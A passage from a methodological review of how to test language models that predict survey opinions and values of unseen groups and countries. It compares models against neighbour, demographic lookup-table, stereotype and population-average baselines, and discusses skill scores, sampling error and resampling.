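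Regional hold-outs are also harder for models, because they are no longer fine-tuned on answers from similar countries. A model that does well has therefore passed a stricter test than one that predicts single countries scattered around the world. But its lead over the baseline may grow simply because the baseline has become worse. Papers should also report the model's own error, so that readers can tell whether it predicted accurately or only beat a weak baseline.

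Cao and colleagues' set of eight African countries is a test of this kind, while their medium-GDP countries are more scattered. Comparing with neighbours would be informative for both sets, but their nearest-country baseline comes from the same appendix as the doubtful population average.

Removing a region does not remove every country culturally related to it. Claessens and colleagues point out that former colonies still share values and institutions with the countries that colonised them. If a test holds out South America, the baseline can still copy answers from Spain or Portugal, and the model can still learn from them. A stricter test would also remove countries that share a main language with the held-out region. In either test, the baseline can still choose the nearest country by income, and Jackson and Medvedev's results suggest that this would remain somewhat useful.

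Countries in the same region also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated countries. Claessens and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated national characteristics that each varied strongly by geography. An ordinary regression found a statistically significant relationship between them in up to 77% of the simulations, when the correct rate was 5%. Beating the baseline on eight neighbouring countries may therefore be little more evidence than beating it on one. Holding out several regions in turn, and treating each region as one case when calculating uncertainty, shows more accurately how well a model generalises.

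Whether to hold out one country at a time or a whole region should depend on the intended use. Someone filling a gap in a well-surveyed region such as Europe can copy a neighbouring country's answers, so the model should have to beat that baseline when single countries are held out. For a part of the world with few surveys, holding out a whole region is closer to the real task.

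## Lookup tables built from demographic data or stereotypes

A lookup table predicts people's answers from attributes such as age, education and religion, so it can capture differences within a held-out group that copying a neighbour ignores. A model that is less accurate than a table fitted on survey data does worse than ordinary demographic statistics. If a model only matches a table built from stereotypes, it may have learned nothing beyond common beliefs about groups.

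### Building the fitted table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng built a demographic lookup table for *When Synthetic Users Fail*, and their method is easy to copy. For the General Social Survey (GSS), it works as follows:

1. For each question, sort the respondents in the fitting data into cells by degree, race, sex and political views.
2. To predict a person's answer, find the cell of people who share all four attributes. If it contains at least 20 respondents, predict their most common answer, or their answer distribution if the test asks for one.
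3. If the cell is smaller than that, use everyone with the same degree and race.
4. If that cell is also too small, use everyone who answered the question.

Moving to broader categories in this way is called back-off. It is necessary because estimates from small cells are noisy. With 20 respondents, a share near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Cells shrink quickly as attributes are added. Five degree levels, three races, two sexes and seven political categories make 210 combinations. The fitting data have about 4,300 answers per question, which is an average of 20 per combination, and many combinations have fewer.

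A fixed cut-off means that one extra respondent can change a prediction sharply. A smoother option is to mix the two levels. If n people in the narrow cell have a share s, and the broader cell has a share b, the prediction is

(n × s + m × b) / (n + m),

where the tester chooses m using the fitting data. With n = 10, s = 80%, b = 60% and m = 20, the prediction is 67%.

Logistic regression gives each attribute a fixed effect on the log-odds of an answer and adds these effects up, instead of using a separate cell for each combination of attributes. It can therefore use many attributes at once and make predictions for combinations that nobody in the fitting data has.

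### Extending the table to a held-out group

For the World Values Survey (WVS), Chen and colleagues use a table that looks up answers by country, education and age, then backs off to country alone, and then to all respondents. A held-out country has no cells at the first two levels, so the table would predict the overall majority answer for everyone there, whatever their age or education. A tester should leave country out and group people only by attributes that the held-out country shares with the seen ones.

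The prediction for the whole group is then a weighted sum. If w is the share of the held-out group with a given combination of attributes, and s is the share of such people in the seen groups who choose an answer, then

predicted share = Σ w × s, summed over the combinations.

Suppose that in countries A, B and C together, religion is important to 60% of people under 40 and 80% of older people, with equal numbers of each. If only 20% of people in D are under 40, the table predicts 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76% for D. This is 2 points off, while the population average is 8 points off. But the table's prediction always falls between 60% and 80%, whatever the mix of ages, so it could never be accurate for a country as secular as C.

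Demographic attributes often improve predictions only slightly over the average answer to each question. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) predicted which of two policy proposals Chilean adults would choose. A rule based only on each proposal's popularity was right 67.9% of the time, and adding demographics raised this to 68.7%. Language models, which had no human choices to learn from, scored 53.0% to 61.4%.

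If a held-out group combines several attributes, its answers can be predicted from groups that share one of them. Suppose 40% of older non-graduates, 50% of older graduates and 60% of young non-graduates agree with a statement. Having a degree adds 10 points among older people, so the prediction for young graduates is 60 + 10 = 70%. Adding effects this way fails if a degree has a different effect on the young. It can also give predictions above 100%. If the three shares were 80%, 95% and 92% respectively, the prediction would be 107%, whereas adding effects on the log-odds scale would give 98%.

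This rule would suit the groups in Robbani's study, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and would be harder to beat than the average of all the other groups. The tester must estimate the effects without data from the held-out group. If that group is young graduates, for example, the figure for all graduates must exclude them. The next section covers a statistical model of typical group departures, which extends this idea.

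A lookup table treats each question separately, so it misses some of the links between a person's answers. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, drew each American's answers at random from the real answer distributions of that person's party. The drawn answers on unrelated issues were only about half as strongly correlated as those in the survey.

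### The fitted table against four language models

Chen and colleagues compared their table with four models on 10 GSS and 16 WVS questions, using about 100 respondents per question. Each model received a demographic profile and gave either one answer or a probability for every option. When it gave probabilities, the most probable option counted as its answer.

| Predictor | GSS, one answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, one answer | WVS, probabilities |
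|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Demographic lookup table | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

On the GSS, the best model tied with the table. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.8 points behind to 2.2 points ahead. Logistic regression scored 62.2%, better than both. It used all seven attributes in the models' prompts, while the table used at most four. However, a random forest with the same seven attributes scored 58.3%, so using more attributes does not guarantee a better result.

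On the WVS, every model scored at least 11 points below the lookup table. Eleven of the 16 questions had ten-point scales, and a uniform guess would have been right about 15% of the time, so some models barely beat guessing. The scores leave out unusable replies. When asked for probabilities on the WVS, Haiku gave invalid replies 40% of the time and Llama 8B 85% of the time. Counting those replies as wrong lowers their scores to 16% and 3%.

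Exact-match accuracy exaggerates the gap between Llama 70B and the table. On the WVS questions, the model's single answers were off by 1.83 scale points on average, only 5% more than the table's 1.74. The table would probably have done better on this measure if it had predicted the median answer in each cell instead of the most common one.

This design tests new individuals rather than new groups. Chen and colleagues fitted the table on other people from the same countries, roughly 700 per country for each WVS question, while the models' prompts contained no survey answers. The results do not show how well either method would do in a country the survey had missed. The data and code are public, so a tester could find out by assigning whole countries, rather than respondents, to the fitting and test halves and changing the back-off order as described above.

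### Filling a table from general beliefs

A stereotype table needs no survey data. The tester divides groups into broad categories and writes down how they expect people in each category to answer. For example, they might estimate that in religious countries, 85% of people find religion important and 15% think most people can be trusted. For D, the real figures are 78% and 22%, so both estimates are off by 7 percentage points.

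That is slightly better than the population average, which misses by 8 points despite using surveys from three countries. A model can therefore beat the population average using only the fact that D is religious. Copying B would still be much more accurate, with an error of 2 points.

The tester has to write down the table's rows before seeing the results and classify D without using its answers. For example, the tester could classify D as religious from census figures on religious membership, but not from its answer to the question about religion.

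A lookup table can be filled with people's guesses about how each group would answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked online workers to estimate how groups such as Democrats, women and Black Americans had answered 100 OpinionQA questions. Other workers guessed how likely some of these groups were to read 235 books. Each question received four guesses. The guesses had an average total variation distance of 0.250 from the real answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.259 for GPT-3.5. The published averages imply that a uniform guess would have scored about 0.30 on the same questions, so the human guesses were not a strong baseline.

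Meister and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Earlier research had found that people are poor at predicting the opinions of the opposite political party, and such guesses are not a sound basis for a survey. On OpinionQA, workers who saw only a group's name did not predict their own group's answers significantly better than other groups' (TVD 0.297 versus 0.322). The headline score of 0.250 also includes workers who saw the group's real answers to five similar questions, so a baseline made only of stereotypes would be somewhat weaker.

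In the book ratings, people and models made the same mistake about Democrats, overestimating how likely they were to read a given book. The models predicted that 13% would be very unlikely to read it and 25% very likely, but the actual figures were 33% and 12%. People's guesses were closer. Showing them real answers about similar books greatly reduced the models' error.

A language model can also fill the table. The tester describes the category without naming the group, for example "a country where most people are religious", and asks the model for the answer distribution. Running the same model again with the country's name shows how much the name adds to the category.

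Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) in effect built such a table for American voters in *Random Silicon Sampling*. They gave GPT-3.5 thousands of invented profiles, drawing each of eight attributes separately from its overall distribution in a real survey, and added up the answers. Among the real respondents, 58.9% chose Joe Biden for president in 2020. Ten simulated samples gave between 56.6% and 58.0%, while profiles that kept the respondents' real combinations of attributes gave 55.6%. Drawing attributes separately ignores the link between party and ideology, so it creates too many profiles such as conservative Democrats. The less realistic profiles produced the closer total, so a good group-level match is weak evidence that the individual entries in a table are right.

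The match was also much worse for some groups than others. On ten policy questions, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.25 for White respondents and 0.63 for Black respondents.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) offers one reason why a model's beliefs about a group may be inaccurate. Online text seldom states its author's identity, so passages that name a group may well be by outsiders. The researchers collected written answers from members of 16 groups and from outsiders imitating them, then compared both with answers from four 2023 models. On opinion questions, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired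 vision, but in only 15 for White people.

### The stereotyping index

Chen and colleagues also measured whether models treat group membership as too informative. They calculated the share of variation in answers that an attribute explains:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation.

η² is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if everyone within each group gives the same answer but the groups differ. The stereotyping index is η² for the model minus η² for people, so a positive index means the attribute explains a larger share of the variation in the model's simulated answers than in people's answers.

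The most striking result is for confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across the seven political categories. This case is extreme, as the median index on the GSS was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and prompt.

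A model can have a high index even if its estimates for each group are accurate, because giving one answer per person also raises the index. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, and 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals say yes to a question. Political views then explain 1% of the variation in answers. A lookup table fitted to correct data that predicts each group's majority answer would give yes for every conservative and no for every liberal, so political views would explain 100% of the variation in its predictions. Testers should calculate the index for the lookup table as well, or draw answers at random from the predicted distributions. Single answers probably don't fully explain the results here, because Sonnet's median index was 0.08 with single answers and 0.10 with probabilities.

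Sample size is another problem. The human figures come from the full survey, but the model figures come from about 100 simulated people per question. Even if k groups do not differ at all, chance differences among n people give an average η² of

(k − 1) / (n − 1).

For seven political categories and 100 people, this bias is 6%. That is far too little to explain the 67% for banks, but it is similar to the median index for several models. For 63 countries and about 90 people per question, the bias would be around 70%. Calculating the human figure from the same people that the model simulated would make the comparison fair.

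Bang and colleagues avoided both problems in their tests of two open models by sampling answers according to the models' probabilities and using equal numbers of real and simulated people. The table shows their results for party identification in up to three US surveys, as multiples of the real values. GPT-6.1-Sol was tested on one survey and gave single answers.

| Model | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Standard deviation within parties | Share of variation explained by party |
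|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.4–1.8 | 0.83–0.91 | 2.5–3.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.6–1.8 | 0.56–0.63 | 3.2–4.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.2 | 0.41 | 7.6 |

Two samples of real people differed by at most 20% on any of these measures, so the exaggeration is real. It was greatest in the most advanced of the three models.

### Do models exaggerate group differences or flatten them?

Chen and colleagues present their finding as the opposite of flattening, the common complaint that models erase differences between people. But researchers use "flattening" for two different errors. Wang and colleagues mean a loss of variety within a group, while others mean that groups become too similar to each other. The stereotyping index cannot separate these errors because it depends on both the gap between groups and the spread within them. If B is the variance of the group averages and W is the variance within groups,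 then

η² = B / (B + W).

The invented figures below are for two groups of equal size on a ten-point scale.

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 and 6 | 2 | 6% |
| Model that doubles the gap | 4.5 and 6.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Model that halves the gap | 5.25 and 5.75 | 0.25 | 50% |

Both models have a stereotyping index of 0.44, although one exaggerates the difference between the groups and the other shrinks it. A model can therefore understate both the difference between groups and the variation within them, and still score as highly stereotyped. Testers should report the difference and the variation separately.

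A result from Chile is close to the last row. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used people's policy choices to place them on a two-dimensional map. With one model, Qwen3-32B, the distance between the average left-wing and right-wing positions was 59% of the real distance, but the total variance was 6% of the real figure. Political identity therefore explained nearly six times as large a share of the variance as it did among real people, even though the left-wing and right-wing averages were closer together.

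Most of these studies find that models' answers vary less within a group than real members' answers do. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models often gave a subgroup's majority answer with much higher probability than real members did. Fine-tuning can worsen or repair this loss of variety (see the earlier section on majority answers).

The evidence on gaps between groups is mixed and seems to depend on the type of group: models place American parties too far apart but often place countries too close together. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found that naming a country moved a model's answers towards that country's values but not far enough, leaving them too close to a Western default. Eriksson and colleagues likewise found that differences between societies were less than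 half their real size. This is probably because online text links American parties to particular opinions far more often than it links most countries to them.

The simulated difference between groups also depends on the model. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked models to rate, as a man or as a woman, how much harm various claims could do. On claims about abortion, the average difference between men and women was 2.09 scale points in ratings from a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, significantly larger than in human ratings. In GPT-4's ratings it was 0.07, significantly smaller than in human ratings. By November 2023, an update to GPT-3.5 had removed most of the exaggeration on this topic.

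Even the direction of a predicted difference between groups can depend on the prompt. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia first gave Qwen3-32B each person's political position as a bare number. In Chile, the model's predicted left-right differences across proposals had a correlation of −0.44 with the real ones, so they were largely reversed. Labelling the ends of the scale as extreme left and extreme right raised the correlation to 0.41.

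### Why matching a stereotype table is weak evidence

Suppose a model predicts 85% and 15% for D, an unseen country, with an error of 7 points. Anyone who knew only that D is religious could have made the same prediction, so the score is not evidence that the model has learned anything specific to D.

Differences within a category are more informative than differences between categories. The stereotype table gives A, B and D the same figure of 85% for religion, but the real figures are 90%, 80% and 78%. A model that correctly predicted those differences would need information that the table lacks. A tester can therefore hold out several religious countries together and check whether the model predicts how they differ. Comparing religious countries with secular ones is a much easier test, because the table can pass it too.

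Questions on which the common belief is wrong also help distinguish predictors that rely on stereotypes from those with accurate information about the groups. A predictor that relies on stereotypes will wrongly predict a large political divide over banks and a strong interest in books among Democrats.

Many stereotypes are partly true, and someone who needs a forecast may reasonably not care where an accurate one comes from if the model has proved accurate on similar groups and questions. But a claim of generalisation also covers groups that do not fit the stereotype, for which a survey would be most valuable. Religion may be a particularly risky basis for such a claim. In Hu and colleagues' results for specific groups, scores dropped most for those defined by religious practice. The drop was about half as large for political groups, at 5.0 points, and only 1.2 points for men and women.

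A model that only ties with the stereotype table may still contain better information. Robbani measured how similarly Mistral-7B represents different groups internally and compared this with how similarly those groups answer surveys. The two correlated at up to 0.63, although changing the group in the prompt barely affected the model's answers. Some of this match came from the wording of the group labels, since similarity in wording alone correlated with similarity in survey answers at 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani controlled for wording, correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 remained for five of the six pairs of attributes. The model therefore contained information about how groups differ that hardly affected its answers.

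## Measuring how much a model adds to the best baseline

A skill score combines a model's error and a baseline's error in one number:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error).

A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are as accurate as the baseline's. The score is negative if the baseline was more accurate, and it has no lower limit.

Suppose a model predicts 74% yes on religion and 27% yes on trust for country D. The real figures are 78% and 22%, so the model misses by 4 and 5 points, an average of 4.5.

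| Baseline | Baseline's average error for D (points) | Model's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 28 | 0.84 |
| Population average | 8 | 0.44 |
| Stereotype table | 7 | 0.36 |
| Nearest seen group (B) | 2 | −1.25 |

The same predictions look excellent compared with a uniform guess and poor compared with a copy of B's answers. The comparison with the best baseline matters most, but the tester should choose that baseline using only the seen groups, just as they choose the number of neighbours. On religion, copying the nearest country did better than averaging on the seen groups, so the nearest-group rule would be the main baseline for D, and the tester would report the others beside it.

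### The origin of skill scores in weather forecasting

Meteorologists needed skill scores because a forecast that never changes can be right nearly all the time. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a district, of which 96.6% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how, within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley made 95 errors and the constant forecast would have made 51, so Finley's skill was 1 − 95/51 = −0.86.

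Forecasts with negative skill can still contain useful information, as Finley's did. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and the constant forecast would have predicted none. Gilbert proposed another score, which subtracts the number of hits expected by chance (about two here). On that score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Finley got 0.216.

Weather forecasters now usually compare their forecasts with climatology, the long-run average for the place and season, or with persistence, which repeats the latest observation. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, says that either may be a better reference than random chance. In value prediction, the equivalent of climatology is the population average, which averages over groups instead of years. The equivalent of persistence is reusing a group's answers from an earlier survey, which is possible only if somebody has surveyed that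 group before.

The best baseline may also be a combination of simpler ones. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* points out that meteorologists had known for decades that combining climatology and persistence beats either alone, but had rarely used the combination as a reference. The earlier compromise between a neighbour's answers and the population average is the same kind of combination.

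### Calculating the score

The tester should average the errors across questions before dividing. Suppose the baseline misses two questions by 1 and 15 points, and the model misses them by 3 and 6. The average errors are 8 and 4.5, so the skill is 1 − 4.5/8 = 0.44. Scoring each question separately gives −2 and 0.60, which average −0.70. This average is negative despite the model's large improvement on the second question, because the baseline happened to be nearly perfect on the first.

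The model's error and the baseline's error must also be computed on the same cells. Language models sometimes give unusable replies, and dropping those replies from the model's score alone can leave the model with easier questions than the baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* avoids this by reporting each model's error next to the baseline's on the same rows. On four measures of error, including EMD, no model did better than tie with its baseline.

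Skill scores are unreliable in small tests. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two forecasters who are equally good and make independent, normally distributed errors. If the score uses squared errors from N forecasts, its expected value is

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2),

although the true skill is 0. With ten forecasts, the expected score is −0.25. The plain difference between the two errors has no such bias, and Wheatcroft recommends it instead. Reporting both is sensible, because the difference also shows whether a gain is large enough to matter. In the example, the model is 3.5 points better than the population average and 2.5 points worse than copying B.

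### Scoring departures

A model can beat the population average on some groups without capturing much about how groups differ, for instance by predicting a question's overall level better. Scoring departures from the population average helps to separate this from predicting group differences. D's real departures are +8 points on religion (78 − 70) and −8 on trust (22 − 30), and the model predicts +4 and −3. Subtracting the average doesn't change the model's error, since the real 78 and the predicted 74 remain 4 points apart, but it removes the differences between questions that inflate pooled correlations.

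Weather forecasters use the anomaly correlation, which compares predicted and real departures. If m is the model's departure in a cell and a is the real one,

anomaly correlation = Σ ma / √(Σ m² × Σ a²).

The model scores 0.99 for D. But D is a correlation, so it doesn't measure size, and two much less accurate models also score 0.99.

| Predicted departures (religion, trust) | Anomaly correlation | Directions right | Skill against the population average |
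|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, −0.3 | 0.99 | 2 of 2 | 0.04 |
| +4, −3 | 0.99 | 2 of 2 | 0.44 |
| +20, −15 | 0.99 | 2 of 2 | −0.19 |

Pattern and size combine in a simple way. For one question and many groups, let r be the correlation between the model's departures and the real ones, and let s be the spread of the model's departures divided by the real spread. If the model has the question's average level right, its skill against the population average, using squared errors, is

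skill = 2rs − s².

This is positive only if s is below 2r, and it is highest when s equals r. A model that does not reliably predict which groups are high and which are low should therefore predict small differences between them.

Eriksson and colleagues found that language models shrink the differences between societies by more than half. The formula suggests that even these reduced differences were, if anything, too large, given how weakly the models' estimates correlated with the real values. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.27, and its estimates had 49% of the real spread. These figures imply a skill of only about 0.02, even after correcting its overall level on every scenario. The equivalent figures are about 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and zero for Claude Opus 4.6. All three are rough because they combine averages over 150 scenarios. Stretching GPT-5's estimates to the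 full real spread would lower its skill to −0.46.

Extra variation between groups is an improvement only if it follows the real pattern. When Eriksson and colleagues wrote the prompts in local languages, the models recovered 22% to 69% of the missing variation. They then asked about four societies in each of four languages. The added variation matched the real differences more closely than the variation from English prompts in only two of the four models.

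A tester can also subtract the model's own average from its predictions, as Eriksson and colleagues do in part of their analysis. This isolates the pattern but, like correlation, does not measure any error in the level.

Both methods need the same reference for every group. If the tester holds out one group at a time and subtracts the average of the others, the leave-one-out trap recurs, this time in the model's favour. A model that predicted 72% yes on religion for all four countries would have departures of +6.0, +2.7, −10.7 and +2.0 for A, B, C and D. These correlate perfectly with the real departures of +24.0, +10.7, −42.7 and +8.0, even though the model's predictions don't differ between countries.

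### Checking the direction

The simplest way to test predicted departures is to count how often the model correctly predicts whether a group is above or below the reference, or which of two groups is higher. For questions with more than two options, the tester has to choose in advance whether to compare mean answers or the share choosing one option.

A coin flip would be right half the time, but it is a weak baseline. A rule such as "older people are more religious" may be right in most countries. The skill score for percentages correct is

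skill = (model's % − baseline's %) / (100 − baseline's %).

Ranking questions by the size of a group difference, as Bafna and colleagues did, does not replace this test. Adding 10 points to every predicted difference would leave the ranking unchanged but could reverse the direction of some differences.

When the true gap between two groups is small, a survey may show the wrong direction. Suppose two groups of 500 people each are close to evenly split, with a true gap of 3 percentage points. Sampling error would reverse the observed gap about 17% of the time, and a perfect model would be marked wrong whenever this happened. A tester can leave out gaps below a threshold fixed in advance, and should report how many pairs remain.

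### The error that sampling alone would leave

Even a perfect prediction of a population's opinions will differ from a survey of some of its members. For a yes/no question with true share p and n respondents, the average difference is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 78% yes, this comes to 1.0 point with 1,000 respondents and 3.3 points with 100. If D's survey had only 100 respondents, a perfect model's skill against the population average would be about 1 − 3.3/8 = 0.59. The 2-point error from copying B would be smaller than the typical sampling error, so it would be partly luck, and the model's score of −1.25 would mean little.

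Wheatcroft objects to ordinary skill scores for this reason, since they measure progress towards a perfect score that nobody can reach. A better scale would end at the lowest attainable error:

adjusted skill = (baseline's error − model's error) / (baseline's error − sampling error).

For the model's predictions for D, the adjusted score is about 0.50 with 1,000 respondents and 0.75 with 100. The adjustment is practical for survey researchers because they can estimate the lowest attainable error from the sample size, whereas Wheatcroft notes that weather forecasters never know theirs. The "gap closed" that Suh and colleagues report is this score with the zero-shot model as the baseline.

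For questions with several options, simulation is easier than a formula. The tester draws n answers at random from the survey's distribution, measures how far the new distribution is from the original, and averages the distance over many draws. This works for TVD, EMD and Jensen-Shannon divergence. Complex samples have more sampling error than simple random samples of the same size, so the tester should replace n with the effective sample size if the survey publishes one.

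Correlations need a different correction. Eriksson and colleagues split the respondents in each society into two halves and correlated the halves' averages across societies. Their typical cell contained 54 ratings. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full sample is 2h/(1 + h), and the highest correlation to expect, even from a perfect model, is the square root of that reliability. With h = 0.68, for example, the reliability is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. In Bafna and colleagues' data, the two halves' rankings of questions by mean answer correlated at 0.98, so noise in the human data explains very little of GPT-4.1's shortfall there.

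### Resampling whole questions

A test with 100 questions and 20 groups has 2,000 cells, but the cells are not independent, because a model that misjudges a question's overall level will be wrong about all 20 groups together. If errors on the same question correlate at 0.3, the variance of the average error is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be for independent cells, and its standard error is 2.6 times as large.

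A bootstrap over questions allows for this:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and keep every group's cell for each question drawn.
2. Calculate the model's and the baseline's average errors on those cells, then the skill score and the plain difference.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The model and the baseline tend to do poorly on the same questions, so using the same draw of questions for both removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty from the comparison.

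Closely related questions should also stay together in resampling. Eriksson and colleagues' 150 scenarios place each of 15 behaviours in ten situations, so they also resampled whole behaviours. They had found that models captured cultural differences better for behaviours that people consider vulgar. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between vulgarity and how well the model captured these differences was 0.51, but with only 15 behaviours to resample, the interval ran from 0.08 to 0.65.

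Results that involve the same groups can also depend on each other. Robbani replaced Mistral-7B's internal activations for one group with those for another, to see whether the answers moved towards the second group's. The test used 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair. For groups defined by race and religion, treating all 240 results as independent gave a p-value of 0.0005 at the most responsive layer. When Robbani treated each pair as a single case, the lowest p-value for any layer was 0.12, which is not significant.

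Resampling questions shows how much a result might change if the same groups were asked different questions. A claim about unseen groups needs a second bootstrap that resamples the held-out groups, or whole regions if the test includes neighbouring countries. With only eight held-out countries, the confidence interval from this second bootstrap will often be wide.

### Reporting unusual groups separately

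An average score can hide which groups a model predicts well. If each of the four countries is held out in turn, the population average misses D by 8 points, B by 11, A by 24 and C by 43 on both questions. C therefore accounts for half of the total error. A perfect model could improve on the population average by 43 points for C but only 8 for D.

Two very different models can have almost the same overall skill here. The first halves the errors for A, B and D but does no better than the population average on C, and scores 0.25. The second only matches the population average on A, B and D but reduces the error for C to 20 points, and scores 0.27. Only the second has learned anything about C, the country that differs from the rest. Its gain should still be compared with that of a stereotype table, since knowing only that C is secular would also reduce the error a great deal.

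The tester must decide which groups are unusual without using the test answers. Picking the groups whose test answers differ most from the population average guarantees that this baseline predicts them badly, and it favours any model that exaggerates differences. The tester can instead identify unusual groups from an earlier wave of the survey, or choose them using half of the questions and score the models on the other half.

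Eriksson and colleagues' results show why the baseline's error should be reported alongside the model's for each group. All four models were less accurate for less developed societies, with correlations between error and the Human Development Index of −0.52 to −0.77. Those societies also tended to have more unusual norms, and their ratings varied less from one scenario to another. Controlling for both removed most of the relationship, and sometimes all of it. Without these controls, the models would seem to lack knowledge about poorer countries. The study measured unusualness as each society's distance from the average of the others, ignoring its overall level. This distance is the error of the population-average baseline, so dividing the model's error by it would give each society its own skill score.

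A model's average error can be no higher for a subgroup even when its predictions for that subgroup are worse by other measures. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a simulator fine-tuned on a small pilot survey. Its average error in predicting individuals' answers was 0.61 both for conservatives and for all 1,392 respondents, but the correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.17 for conservatives and 0.37 overall. A measure of whether predicted answers depended on respondents' characteristics in the right way fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 for conservatives. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 215 conservatives and the interval for the 0.40 ran from 0.00 to 0.65.

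### A model of European groups that beats a strong baseline

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports a gain over both the population average and at least one other baseline. Imam fine-tuned an open-weight language model on over 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. The model starts from a reference, such as the national figure for a question, and directly predicts how far a group differs from it.

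The strongest baseline is a statistical model that estimates how far people with certain attributes usually are from the national figure, then applies the same adjustment to new questions. If people under 30 are typically 6 points below the national figure on questions about religion, and 50% of the country says yes to a new religion question, the model predicts that 44% of people under 30 will say yes.

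On 278 held-out questions, the average TVD was 0.0556 for the national figure, 0.0509 for the statistical model and 0.0449 for the language model. The language model's skill is therefore 0.19 against the national figure and 0.12 against the statistical model. Simple demographic patterns account for 44% of its improvement over the national figure, and the language model adds the other 56%. In absolute terms, the total improvement is about one answer in a hundred.

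Sampling error may make the model seem less skilful than it is. If a typical group had 300 respondents, sampling alone would produce a TVD of about 0.023 on an evenly split yes/no question, which is half of the model's error. Adjusted for sampling error, the model's skill against the national figure would then be about 0.33.

The gain depends on the model having been trained on similar surveys. Almost all of the 278 questions came from survey families in its training data, which also included most of the groups. The national figure was more accurate than the model on all four sources outside the main training families.

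| Source | Cells | National figure (TVD) | Imam's model (TVD) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social attitudes survey | 3,095 | 0.0795 | 0.0815 | −0.03 |
| Transit passenger survey | 507 | 0.0573 | 0.0607 | −0.06 |
| Migration attitudes study | 3,820 | 0.0422 | 0.0508 | −0.20 |
| Travel surveys | 159 | 0.101 | 0.108 | −0.07 |

The travel result is uncertain. It rests on 11 questions, and the interval for the difference in TVD runs from 0.002 in the model's favour to 0.018 against it. The 278 questions also include those from the migration study, so the overall gain comes despite a loss there.

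The direction test gives similar results. On opinion surveys from the training families, Imam's model predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model. That is a skill of 0.30 against the statistical model and 0.68 against a coin flip. On the travel surveys, Imam's model was right for 56% of 605 pairs, only slightly better than chance.

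Persistence was a stronger baseline. It assumes that each group's gap from the national figure stays the same between survey waves, and it predicted one set of later results more accurately than the language model did. This makes it a good baseline to try first when an earlier wave of the same survey is available.

Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, two general-purpose models from Anthropic, tied with Imam's model on surveys from the training families and were more accurate on new questions. Imam compared the models on 1,000 cells from new questions but does not give the national figure's error for those cells. The closest available errors are 0.0556 for all 278 questions and 0.0506 for 2,145 cells from later surveys. Neither can be used to calculate the skill score, because the 1,000 cells may be easier or harder to predict. The comparison therefore does not show how much Claude or Imam's model added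 to the national figure.

In an earlier version of the system, Imam used half of a survey's questions to decide when to trust the model. This "evidence gate" went back to the reference where the model's adjustments did not help. The gate would be useful for unfamiliar surveys like the four in the table, but it requires some of the group answers that the model is supposed to predict.

Imam's results are good evidence that a language model can learn how European groups seen in training differ on new questions when the national answer is already known. They are much weaker evidence that it can do this for groups missing from training. Imam also sells the product. The fine-tuned weights and the data are closed, so other researchers cannot recompute the baselines or hold out whole groups.

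## How often reported accuracy survives the baselines

The counts in this section come from 28 studies. All are from 2025 or 2026 except one from October 2024, which is included because it reports an unusually full set of baselines. Each study had to predict values, opinions or life satisfaction for groups, countries or people whose answers to the test questions were not in the fitting data, and report an accuracy or error score that could also be computed for a baseline. A prompted model is not fitted to anyone's answers, so all of its targets qualify. The studies were selected without a systematic search.

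Two of the studies ran two separate tests each, which makes 30 tests. A simple baseline here means one of the rules from the earlier sections or an ordinary statistical model such as a regression. The uniform guess does not count. Each test has one of five outcomes:

- **No such baseline:** the paper reports none, or only random guessing or an oracle.
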